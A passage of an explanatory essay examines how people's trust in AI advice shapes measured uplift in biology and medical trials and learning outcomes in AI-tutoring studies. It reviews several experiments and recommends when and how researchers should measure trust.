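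Uplift also depends on how well people can tell right advice from wrong. In an earlier example, the AI was right 80% of the time, and people followed 90% of its right advice and 30% of its wrong advice. They followed 78% of its advice overall and gained 33 points. If they had followed 78% of each, they would have gained only 23.4 points. So even if trust completely determined how often people follow an AI, it could still leave much of the difference in uplift unexplained.

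### Getting good answers from an AI

In many trials, participants decide whether to ask the AI for help and how to word their questions. Even a good model may answer a vague question badly. The *a* in the formula should therefore be the accuracy of the answers participants get, which may be much lower than the model's test score.

In a trial of medical advice for the public, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean and colleagues found a large gap between how well language models performed alone and how well people performed with their help. They asked 1,298 people in the UK to read medical scenarios, identify conditions that could explain them and decide what kind of care to seek. Given the scenarios directly, the models identified relevant conditions in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 35% of cases, no better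 than a control group without them.

Low trust alone is unlikely to explain this result. If participants had received answers that were right 95% of the time, zero uplift would mean they had followed none of them. Participants often gave the models incomplete information, and some failed to pick out a correct suggestion from several.

AI literacy, or skill in using AI, mainly affects the quality of the answers people get, while trust mainly affects whether they follow them. Researchers can't measure one as a substitute for the other, because the two may have opposite effects on the results. Suppose inexperienced users get answers that are right 70% of the time and follow 90% of them, while experienced users get answers that are right 80% of the time but are warier and follow 60%. If both groups would be right half the time without AI, it raises the accuracy of both by 18 percentage points.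 Researchers who recorded only experience would conclude that it made no difference, although skill and trust both mattered.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the research organisation Active Site. In the trial, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through five practical biology tasks. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group.

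| | With AI | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core series of three tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Succeeded at growing cells, the first of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but so few people completed the core series that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. They later combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

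Between week 2 and week 8, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the first group's disappointment to the AI's limitations rather than the difficulty of the work.

The belief that an AI has helped is close to trust, except that trust is about what the AI will do next. If participants followed less of the AI's advice as they became disappointed, the overall result averages over weeks in which *f* was changing. The paper's main text doesn't report a measure of trust or how often participants followed the advice, so readers can't tell whether this happened.

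Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helped some kinds of people more than others with growing cells. They found no clear evidence that its effect depended on previous experience of AI (P = 0.12), previous experience of biology (P = 0.27) or score on a reasoning test (P = 0.90). The result for AI experience doesn't rule out an effect of trust, because experienced users may get better answers but trust them less.

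Among participants with access to AI, how much they used it did not predict success either. Use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. The odds of success were an estimated 1.39 times as high for heavier users, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73. Amount of use is also a poor measure of trust, since someone may send an AI dozens of messages because they trust it or because its first suggestions failed.

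### A button that did not exist

A much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory involved the kind of error that might change participants' trust partway through. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a three-day biology procedure. All ten could use the internet, and five could also use OpenAI's o1 model.

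Three of the five people with AI completed the procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with AI and three without it had succeeded. Experts helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. With only five people in each group, one person's result changes the completion rate by 20 percentage points, and Romero-Severson and colleagues don't present the difference as statistically significant.

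While the study was being designed, volunteers used an earlier version of ChatGPT that also had vision and voice features. It often told them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have, which caused substantial confusion. The o1 model seemed to fix the problem, though participants complained that its answers were too long.

When the AI tells a volunteer to press a button that doesn't exist, the mistake mostly wastes time, because the volunteer can't follow the instruction. It could do more harm if the volunteer then ignored the AI's next ten instructions and nine of them were right. A beginner might instead assume that they had misunderstood the equipment and keep trusting the AI. The paper reports no measure of trust, so it's unclear which reaction was more common.

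Romero-Severson and colleagues advise observers to record how participants interact with an AI and not to infer what they are thinking or feeling. This is a good reason not to guess at trust from someone's expression or the tone of their messages, but observers can still ask participants how much they trust the AI.

### What guidance tells researchers to record

Existing guidance says a lot about skill in using AI and very little about trust.

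In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could assist with chemical or biological harm. For an appendix on uplift trials, they interviewed people who had run such trials. Several recommended collecting data on participants' education, knowledge of the subject, experience of AI and "cognitive or behavioral features". Many also said participants use AI less than researchers expect, while some said participants can use it too much and forget they also have the internet. Trust might explain either pattern, but the appendix doesn't list it among the things to record.

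Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running trials of AI assistance. They list nine challenges in their summary and don't name trust in any of them. They do discuss differences in AI literacy and list ways to deal with them, such as testing participants' proficiency, training everyone and accounting for skill in the analysis.

Paskov and colleagues also discuss expectancy effects, in which people's expectations of AI change the results. Participants know whether they have an AI, so researchers can't blind them to it as they could with a placebo in a drug trial. Paskov and colleagues say that researchers can treat these effects as a distortion to minimise or as part of how people use AI. The right choice depends on the purpose of the trial. A company that wants to know what a model can do should try to remove the effects, while a hospital that wants to know how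 its staff will perform should keep them.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) comes closest to recommending a measure of trust. The last of its 33 guidelines recommends recording participants' previous use of AI, AI literacy and "attitudes" before random assignment. Attitudes include trust, although the guideline doesn't name it. It also recommends recording self-efficacy, which is close to the self-confidence that people may weigh against their trust in an AI. According to the paper, AI literacy and expertise will probably have the strongest influence on how much AI helps, and nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

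| Guidance | Skill or experience with AI | Closest item to trust |
|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues | Yes | Cognitive or behavioural features |
| Paskov and colleagues | Yes | Expectations of AI |
| *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* | Yes | Attitudes |

The guidelines also describe how expectations can affect the group without AI. People who believe they are missing out on a useful tool may get discouraged and make less effort, or work harder to prove they can manage without it. Suppose discouragement lowers the control group's accuracy from 50% to 47%. An AI that raises accuracy to 77% would then seem to add 30 points instead of 27. In the Active Site trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, so they may well have been discouraged, although there is no sign of this in the effort they reported.

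### General trust and trust in a particular AI

People's general readiness to trust technology, which a trial could measure with a standard questionnaire, has been a poor guide to whether they follow an AI. Srinivasan and Thomason cite two earlier studies in which it did not predict reliance, and it didn't predict the military aviators' use of automation either. Trust in the particular AI was a better predictor in Srinivasan and Thomason's own experiments.

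General questions about trust in technology may be poor predictors of whether people follow an AI's advice, partly because they don't specify which technology. A doctor may trust navigation apps and spreadsheets but not an AI that reads scans, so her average opinion of technology is of little use in predicting whether she will follow the AI's reading of a scan.

Trust recorded at the start of a study can still predict some outcomes. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) argues that people respond to chatbots differently depending on characteristics such as personality and previous experience. It cites a four-week randomised experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which people who trusted the chatbot more at the start became more emotionally dependent on it. However, a person can be emotionally dependent on a chatbot without following its advice about their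 work.

Trust in a particular AI changes with experience, which is a drawback in a profile variable. A rating taken just before a decision is therefore likely to predict that decision best, but by then the person has usually been using the AI for some time. A rating taken before the trial avoids this problem but may reflect little more than the AI's reputation.

### Trust measured too late

How researchers can use a measure of trust depends on when they take it. A *moderator* is a characteristic, fixed before treatment, that the size of the treatment's effect depends on. A *mediator* is something the treatment changes that in turn affects the outcome. Trust measured before random assignment can be a moderator, but trust measured after people have used the AI may be a mediator, and treating it as a moderator can produce false results.

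Suppose an AI has no effect on success. Half the participants are skilled and succeed 80% of the time, and the other half are unskilled and succeed 40% of the time. Skilled people notice the AI's mistakes and end up with low trust in it, while unskilled people miss them and end up with high trust. In the control group, nobody has seen the AI make a mistake, so everyone reports high trust.

| | With AI | Without AI | Apparent uplift |
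|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| People with high trust at the end | 40% | 60% | −20 points |

The second row compares only the unskilled people in one group with everyone in the other, so the AI appears to do great harm to people who trust it. If researchers had divided participants by their trust before assignment, the two groups would have had the same mix of skilled and unskilled people, apart from chance differences.

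This could easily happen in practice, because opinions of AI in the two groups of the Active Site trial moved in opposite directions. The trial's "baseline" surveys took place in the fifth of 39 sessions, after participants had started work with or without AI. The delay matters little for facts such as level of education, but four sessions could be enough to change someone's opinion of an AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that collecting baseline data after random assignment introduces bias.

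Adjusting for later trust can also hide a real effect. If an AI helps people partly because good early experiences encourage them to use it more, comparing people who end with equal trust removes that part of the benefit from the estimate. Later trust ratings are still worth collecting as an outcome of the trial. But to find out whether trust causes the uplift, researchers would have to vary trust at random, for example by telling only some participants how accurate the AI is.

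### How many people a comparison needs

Trials need about four times as many participants to show that uplift depends on trust as to show that there is any uplift, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. If researchers split participants into two equal halves, the estimate of uplift in each half has twice the variance of the overall estimate, because it comes from half as many people. Subtracting one half's estimate from the other's adds the two variances, so the difference has four times the variance of the overall estimate.

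In the opening example, people who follow 90% of the advice gain 27 points and people who follow 30% gain 9. In a trial with equal numbers of both, the average gain and the difference between the two types are both 18 points. If each person attempts one problem, a trial with the usual standards (an 80% chance of detecting the effect at P < 0.05) needs about 230 people to detect the average gain and about 890 to detect the difference.

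That case is optimistic because it assumes that researchers can perfectly identify who will follow 90% of the advice. Stated trust is often only weakly related to how much advice people follow. If the more trusting half of a sample follow 70% of the advice and the rest follow 50%, their uplifts differ by only 6 points, and a trial would need about 8,100 people to detect the difference.

Half of the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had about 110 participants or fewer, and only three had more than 1,000. Most trials of this kind are therefore too small to show whether trust matters. The Active Site result for previous AI experience has the same problem. If researchers split the participants into halves by experience, the trial would reliably detect a difference in AI's effect between the halves only if it were enormous. For example, AI might have to raise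 success at growing cells from 55% to 84% in one half and lower it from 55% to 44% in the other.

Giving each person many problems would help by reducing the variation that comes from luck. Researchers can also combine results from many trials, but only if those trials used the same questions about trust.

### What to record, and when

The small samples are a reason not to draw conclusions about trust from a single trial, but asking participants about it is still worthwhile and takes less than a minute. Even in a trial with ten people, it would help readers to know that nine of them expected the AI to be nearly always right.

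The best time to ask participants how much they trust the AI is before random assignment, after everyone has briefly tried it on a few practice problems. Participants then have a particular system in mind, and their answers can't depend on which group they end up in. The Active Site trial had an opportunity to do this during its four hours of AI training. The practice should be short, because it also lets the control group try an AI that they won't have during the trial.

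Researchers could ask participants how much they trust this AI to help with this task, from 0 to 10. To make the answer easier to interpret, they could also ask how many out of ten similar problems participants expect the AI to get right, and how many they expect to get right alone. The first estimate can be compared with the AI's real accuracy, and the second helps distinguish people who doubt the AI from people who are sure of themselves. Skill in using AI needs its own measure, preferably a short test, since people who have used chatbots for years may still write poor questions.

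In a small trial, researchers can also divide participants into higher-trust and lower-trust groups and randomise within each, so that most of the higher-trust participants don't end up in the same arm by chance. They should state in advance how they will analyse trust, then report the estimated uplift at different levels of trust with its margin of error. Reporting only that trust "was not a significant moderator" could mean that trust made no difference or that the trial was too small to tell.

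During the task, researchers should record separately how often people follow right and wrong advice. They can use these rates to explain why an AI produced little uplift. If people reject most of its right answers, a better model may not help much until they accept more of them. If people accept most of its wrong answers, a better model or an easier way to check its answers would help. Asking participants for their own answer before every piece of advice could change what they do, so it may be better to ask on a random sample of problems.

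Researchers can compare people's decisions in practical work with the AI's advice, even though such work rarely has a single answer to accept or reject. In the Active Site trial, participants had to request materials from a list. People with AI made their first requests sooner but were about as likely as those without it to request the right materials, and the models often suggested wrong ones. Comparing each participant's requests with the suggestions in their chat log would show how often people followed wrong suggestions and how often they disregarded right ones.

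## Trust and learning when an AI gives the instruction

A hospital nurse who accepts a correct answer from a dosing program has done her job, which is to give the right dose today. Nursing trainees use the same program to learn to work out doses later, perhaps when the program is down, so a trainee who accepts a correct answer without practising the calculation may have wasted the exercise.

The usual definitions of error in trust don't account for whether a trainee learns. A trainee who copies only right answers never over-relies, and if the program is always right, her complete trust in it is perfectly calibrated, but she may still learn nothing. Mistrust does a different kind of harm, because a trainee who doubts the program may never use the lesson.

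### Scores with and without the AI

Suppose three trainees can each solve 40% of dose problems alone, and they practise on 40 more with access to an AI that is right 95% of the time. Suppose also that each problem they solve themselves and then check against the AI's answer adds 1 percentage point to their unaided score. Solving a problem without the AI adds half a point, and copying the AI's answer adds nothing.

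| How the trainee practises | Score during practice | Score after losing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Copies every answer | 95% | 40% |
| Tries each problem, then hands in the AI's answer | 95% | 80% |
| Ignores the AI | 50% | 60% |

The first two trainees both hand in the AI's answer every time and may trust it equally, but one ends up 40 points ahead of the other. During practice, the copier scores 45 points higher than the trainee who ignored the AI, but she scores 20 points lower on a test without it. Practice scores alone therefore don't show how much a trainee learned, just as the number of tasks that novice programmers completed with Copilot doesn't show how well they learned to program.

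Real experiments have found the same reversal. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practised maths with or without GPT-4. Students with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice but 17% worse on a later exam without it. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports that a version that gave only tutoring-style guidance avoided the harm.

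But that kind of guidance doesn't guarantee learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) describes a trial in which 452 programming students at TU Munich did a 90-minute Java exercise with ChatGPT, with an AI tutor designed to guide them, or without AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise than the students without AI, but neither learned more, as measured by a supervised test without assistance.

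In other experiments, students did learn more. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) had 334 university students study economics texts for an exam that paid them for good results. Students who could use an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on the unaided exam than those with only the textbook. Students who had to read alone for ten minutes before using the tutor scored 0.13 higher, which was not statistically significant.

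One possible reason for the difference is that ChatGPT can write the code in a programming exercise, whereas a tutor that answers questions about a text still leaves the student to read it. Fischer and colleagues found that the tutor did not reduce reading effort. If that is the reason, learning depends mostly on whether the AI replaces the work that people learn from, and trust matters only because it affects how much of that work they hand over.

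### Step-by-step guidance in augmented reality

Augmented reality headsets lay digital instructions over the user's view of the real world, so a beginner can carry out a procedure one step at a time. In the University of Vienna master's thesis *Investigating Trust in AI and Overreliance on AI-Generated Guidance*, Rejc (2026) tested how people use such instructions when a language model provides them.

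Participants followed a recipe to mix coloured water on a small laboratory rig with pumps and vessels. They could use the headset to read a manual and ask an AI assistant for the next step, while coloured boxes marked the relevant parts of the rig. Each person did three tasks of increasing difficulty.

In the first study, 18 people had the manual and a highly accurate assistant, and another 18 had only the manual. Trust hardly changed over the three tasks. Among people with the assistant, those who trusted AI more found the tasks less demanding (correlations of −0.59 to −0.71), either because they handed more of the thinking over to it or because people who found the tasks easy credited the system.

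The second study gave 18 new people an assistant that was wrong on three of the 16 steps in the first task (about 81% accuracy) and right on everything afterwards. The errors were plausible, but participants could catch them by checking the manual, which was always right. The relevant page appeared next to the chat window. Participants followed 39% of the wrong instructions.

| | Followed no wrong instructions (7 people) | Followed at least one (11 people) |
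|---|---|---|
| Trust before the tasks (1 to 5) | 2.98 | 3.14 |
| Trust after the first task | 2.17 | 2.92 |
| Steps done correctly, first task | 94% | 69% |
| Steps done correctly, second task | 96% | 89% |
| Steps done correctly, third task | 88% | 77% |

People who had followed more of the wrong instructions had higher trust after the first task (a correlation of 0.59) and performed worse (−0.76). Rejc concludes that misplaced trust can lead to over-reliance and poorer performance.

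The timing of the ratings allows the opposite explanation, that people trusted the AI less because they had caught its errors. Before the tasks, the two groups' trust differed by only 0.16 points, and most of the later gap appeared during the task in which the AI made its errors. Even this pattern is uncertain, because there were few participants and the difference between the groups' changes in trust was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

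The link with performance is partly automatic, since following a wrong instruction normally means getting a step wrong. The 11 people who followed any wrong instructions followed an average of 1.9, which would account for about 12 points of the 25-point gap between the groups. They also did worse on the later tasks, when the assistant made no mistakes. They may have been less skilled at this kind of work, which would explain both their performance and their failure to notice errors.

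Eye-tracking across the three tasks showed that people with higher trust spent more time looking at the chat window (a correlation of 0.33) and less at the manual (−0.33). The reported p-values of about 0.01 to 0.02 match a sample of 54 independent observations, but the data came from 18 people measured three times each, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

Time spent on the manual also had no clear relationship with following wrong instructions (−0.10). People can look at a page without checking the AI's instruction against it, and Rejc's definition of over-reliance could include people who consulted the manual and still followed the wrong step. The eye-tracking therefore suggests that trust affects where people look, but not that looking at the manual helped them avoid wrong instructions.

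A second questionnaire, about trust in language models, did not predict who followed wrong instructions (0.17). This may be because its questions were less consistent, or because people don't think of headset guidance as a chatbot. In *From Following to Understanding* (2025), all 16 participants said they were generally sceptical of what language models produce, but they were less sceptical of instructions in augmented reality, which they described as part of the physical task.

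Everyone in Rejc's second study had the manual and the assistant throughout, so their scores measure how well they performed with help. Neither study tested people later without help, so the thesis can't show whether people who followed the guidance closely would have remembered the procedure the next day, or whether those who checked it would have remembered more.

### Relying on a less trusted source

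For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students for about an hour each. The students compared pairs of explanations of electrical engineering, one by a human and one by an AI, first without source labels and then with labels that were sometimes wrong. They also talked about where they go for help.

The students trusted teaching assistants and lecturers more than AI, but said they relied on AI more. They worried about looking incompetent in front of an expert or taking up the expert's time, while AI was private and always available. One student who called AI "terrible at math" also said, "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option."

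The weighing view predicts this once the embarrassment of asking is included. Suppose a correct explanation is worth 10 to a student, and a teaching assistant is right 95% of the time and a chatbot 70% of the time. On average, the teaching assistant's help is worth 9.5 before subtracting the embarrassment of asking, and the chatbot's is worth 7. If the embarrassment subtracts more than 2.5, the student will ask the chatbot despite trusting it less.

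Pal and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance can operate independently in education. Their evidence is mostly about whom students ask, which is a separate decision from whether to follow the answer. A student who often consults a chatbot but checks what it tells her isn't over-relying on it, and one participant said that she could check its answers without anyone judging her. The study also relied on students' own accounts of their behavior, and its sample of eight people from one field is too small and narrow to show how common the pattern is.

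### Measuring both trust and learning

To show that trust affects learning, an experiment would need to measure trust before the lessons and test people without the AI afterwards. Experiments that do both are hard to find. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) comes close, as it reports test scores and people's ratings of the AI agents that taught them. Participants had a lesson with an AI tutor, with AI "peers", with both or with neither.

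| Lesson support | Test accuracy | Said they had learned something |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 43% |
| AI peers | 48% | 70% |
| AI tutor | 59% | 83% |
| Both | 65% | 79% |

The paper suggests that participants calibrated their trust in the agents. But these averages compare types of lesson, so we can't tell from them whether people who trusted the tutor more learned more from it. A sense of having learned can be misleading, because the share of people who felt they had learned something was 27 percentage points higher with AI peers alone than without any AI, but accuracy was only about 6 points higher.

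In *SRLAgent* (2025), 16 people who used an AI study tool rated their trust in AI at 4.66 before using it and 4.91 afterwards. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the result is compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of more than half a point.

Trials can exclude the people for whom trust matters most. *StudentBench* (2026) found that an hour of AI tutoring and an hour of human tutoring led to equivalent gains on questions from the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school. The researchers excluded sessions in which students made little effort, answered too quickly or kept switching browser tabs. Those exclusions make sense for comparing tutors, but students who mistrust an AI tutor may well behave in these ways, so the result applies to students who take the lesson seriously.

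### Why some students use an AI tutor and others don't

AI use differed greatly between two large school trials from 2026. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in Sierra Leone. Teachers in half of the 48 classes built Gemini, Google's AI, into two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee over two years. In randomly chosen year groups, students who were behind in maths practised on Khan Academy, an online learning platform, where they could ask an AI tutor, Khanmigo, for help.

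| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|
| Who started the conversation with the AI | Teachers, as a class activity | Mostly students, when they wanted help |
| Use of the AI | 69% of students reached the planned 12 hours | The median student messaged it on a third of practice days |
| Effect on maths scores | 0.26 standard deviations over the trial | 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations per school year |
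| Measure of students' trust | None listed | None listed |

Neither trial provides evidence that students in Tennessee trusted the AI less. Students might not message Khanmigo because they think it is unreliable or because they want to finish quickly, and the message records would look the same in both cases.

The most obvious alternative explanation for the high uptake is that teachers directed it. In Sierra Leone, the teacher introduced the topic, wrote opening prompts for students to type, put the students in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. A student who mistrusted Gemini would still have spent the lesson using it. The high uptake therefore isn't evidence of high trust, although teachers said that students were enthusiastic.

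Motivation probably mattered too. Khanmigo is designed to ask questions and withhold answers, so even a student who trusts it completely can't finish sooner by copying answers from it. In the second year, the median student messaged it in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of students' messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning, while 39.4% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions and 12.6% were replies such as "idk" or requests for the answer.

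The effort of opening the tutor doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by default, but Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students sent messages. They mention habit and reluctance to seek help as possible reasons, and Khan Academy's leaders have said that students often struggle to put their questions into words.

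Even when all students use an AI, their prior skill affects how much they gain from it. In Sierra Leone, the benefit was larger for students who started stronger in maths. The estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a student who started one standard deviation above average and about 0.06 for one who started equally far below. Google & Fab AI suspect that motivation, reading and digital skills hold weaker students back. A student who can't follow a written explanation may gain little from it, however much they trust its source.

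These trials also can't isolate the AI's effect on learning. The Sierra Leone classes got a new lesson format along with Gemini, and the comparison classes got neither. In Tennessee, students gained 0.0072 standard deviations per hour of practice. Other researchers had estimated hourly gains of 0.0047 to 0.0086 for Khan Academy without the tutor, so most of the Tennessee gain may have come from the practice itself.

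*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a learning gain of 0.32 standard deviations when instructors designed AI tools for their own classes. The researchers measured learning mostly with supervised pen-and-paper exams, so the gain reflects what students could do without AI. The instructors' involvement may have helped, for example, by fitting the AI to the course or giving students a reason to use it.

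Researchers can separate the effect of using an AI tutor from students' reasons for choosing it by requiring some students to use it. Oreopoulos and Low describe a smaller experiment, in a single class, that varied at random whether students had access to an AI tutor and whether they had to consult it after a mistake. AI help made students more accurate on the next question. Its effect on a short test a week later was positive but small and imprecise. Students who are required to open a tutor may not think about its hints, so asking about their trust beforehand would show whether compulsory use helps sceptics as much as enthusiasts.
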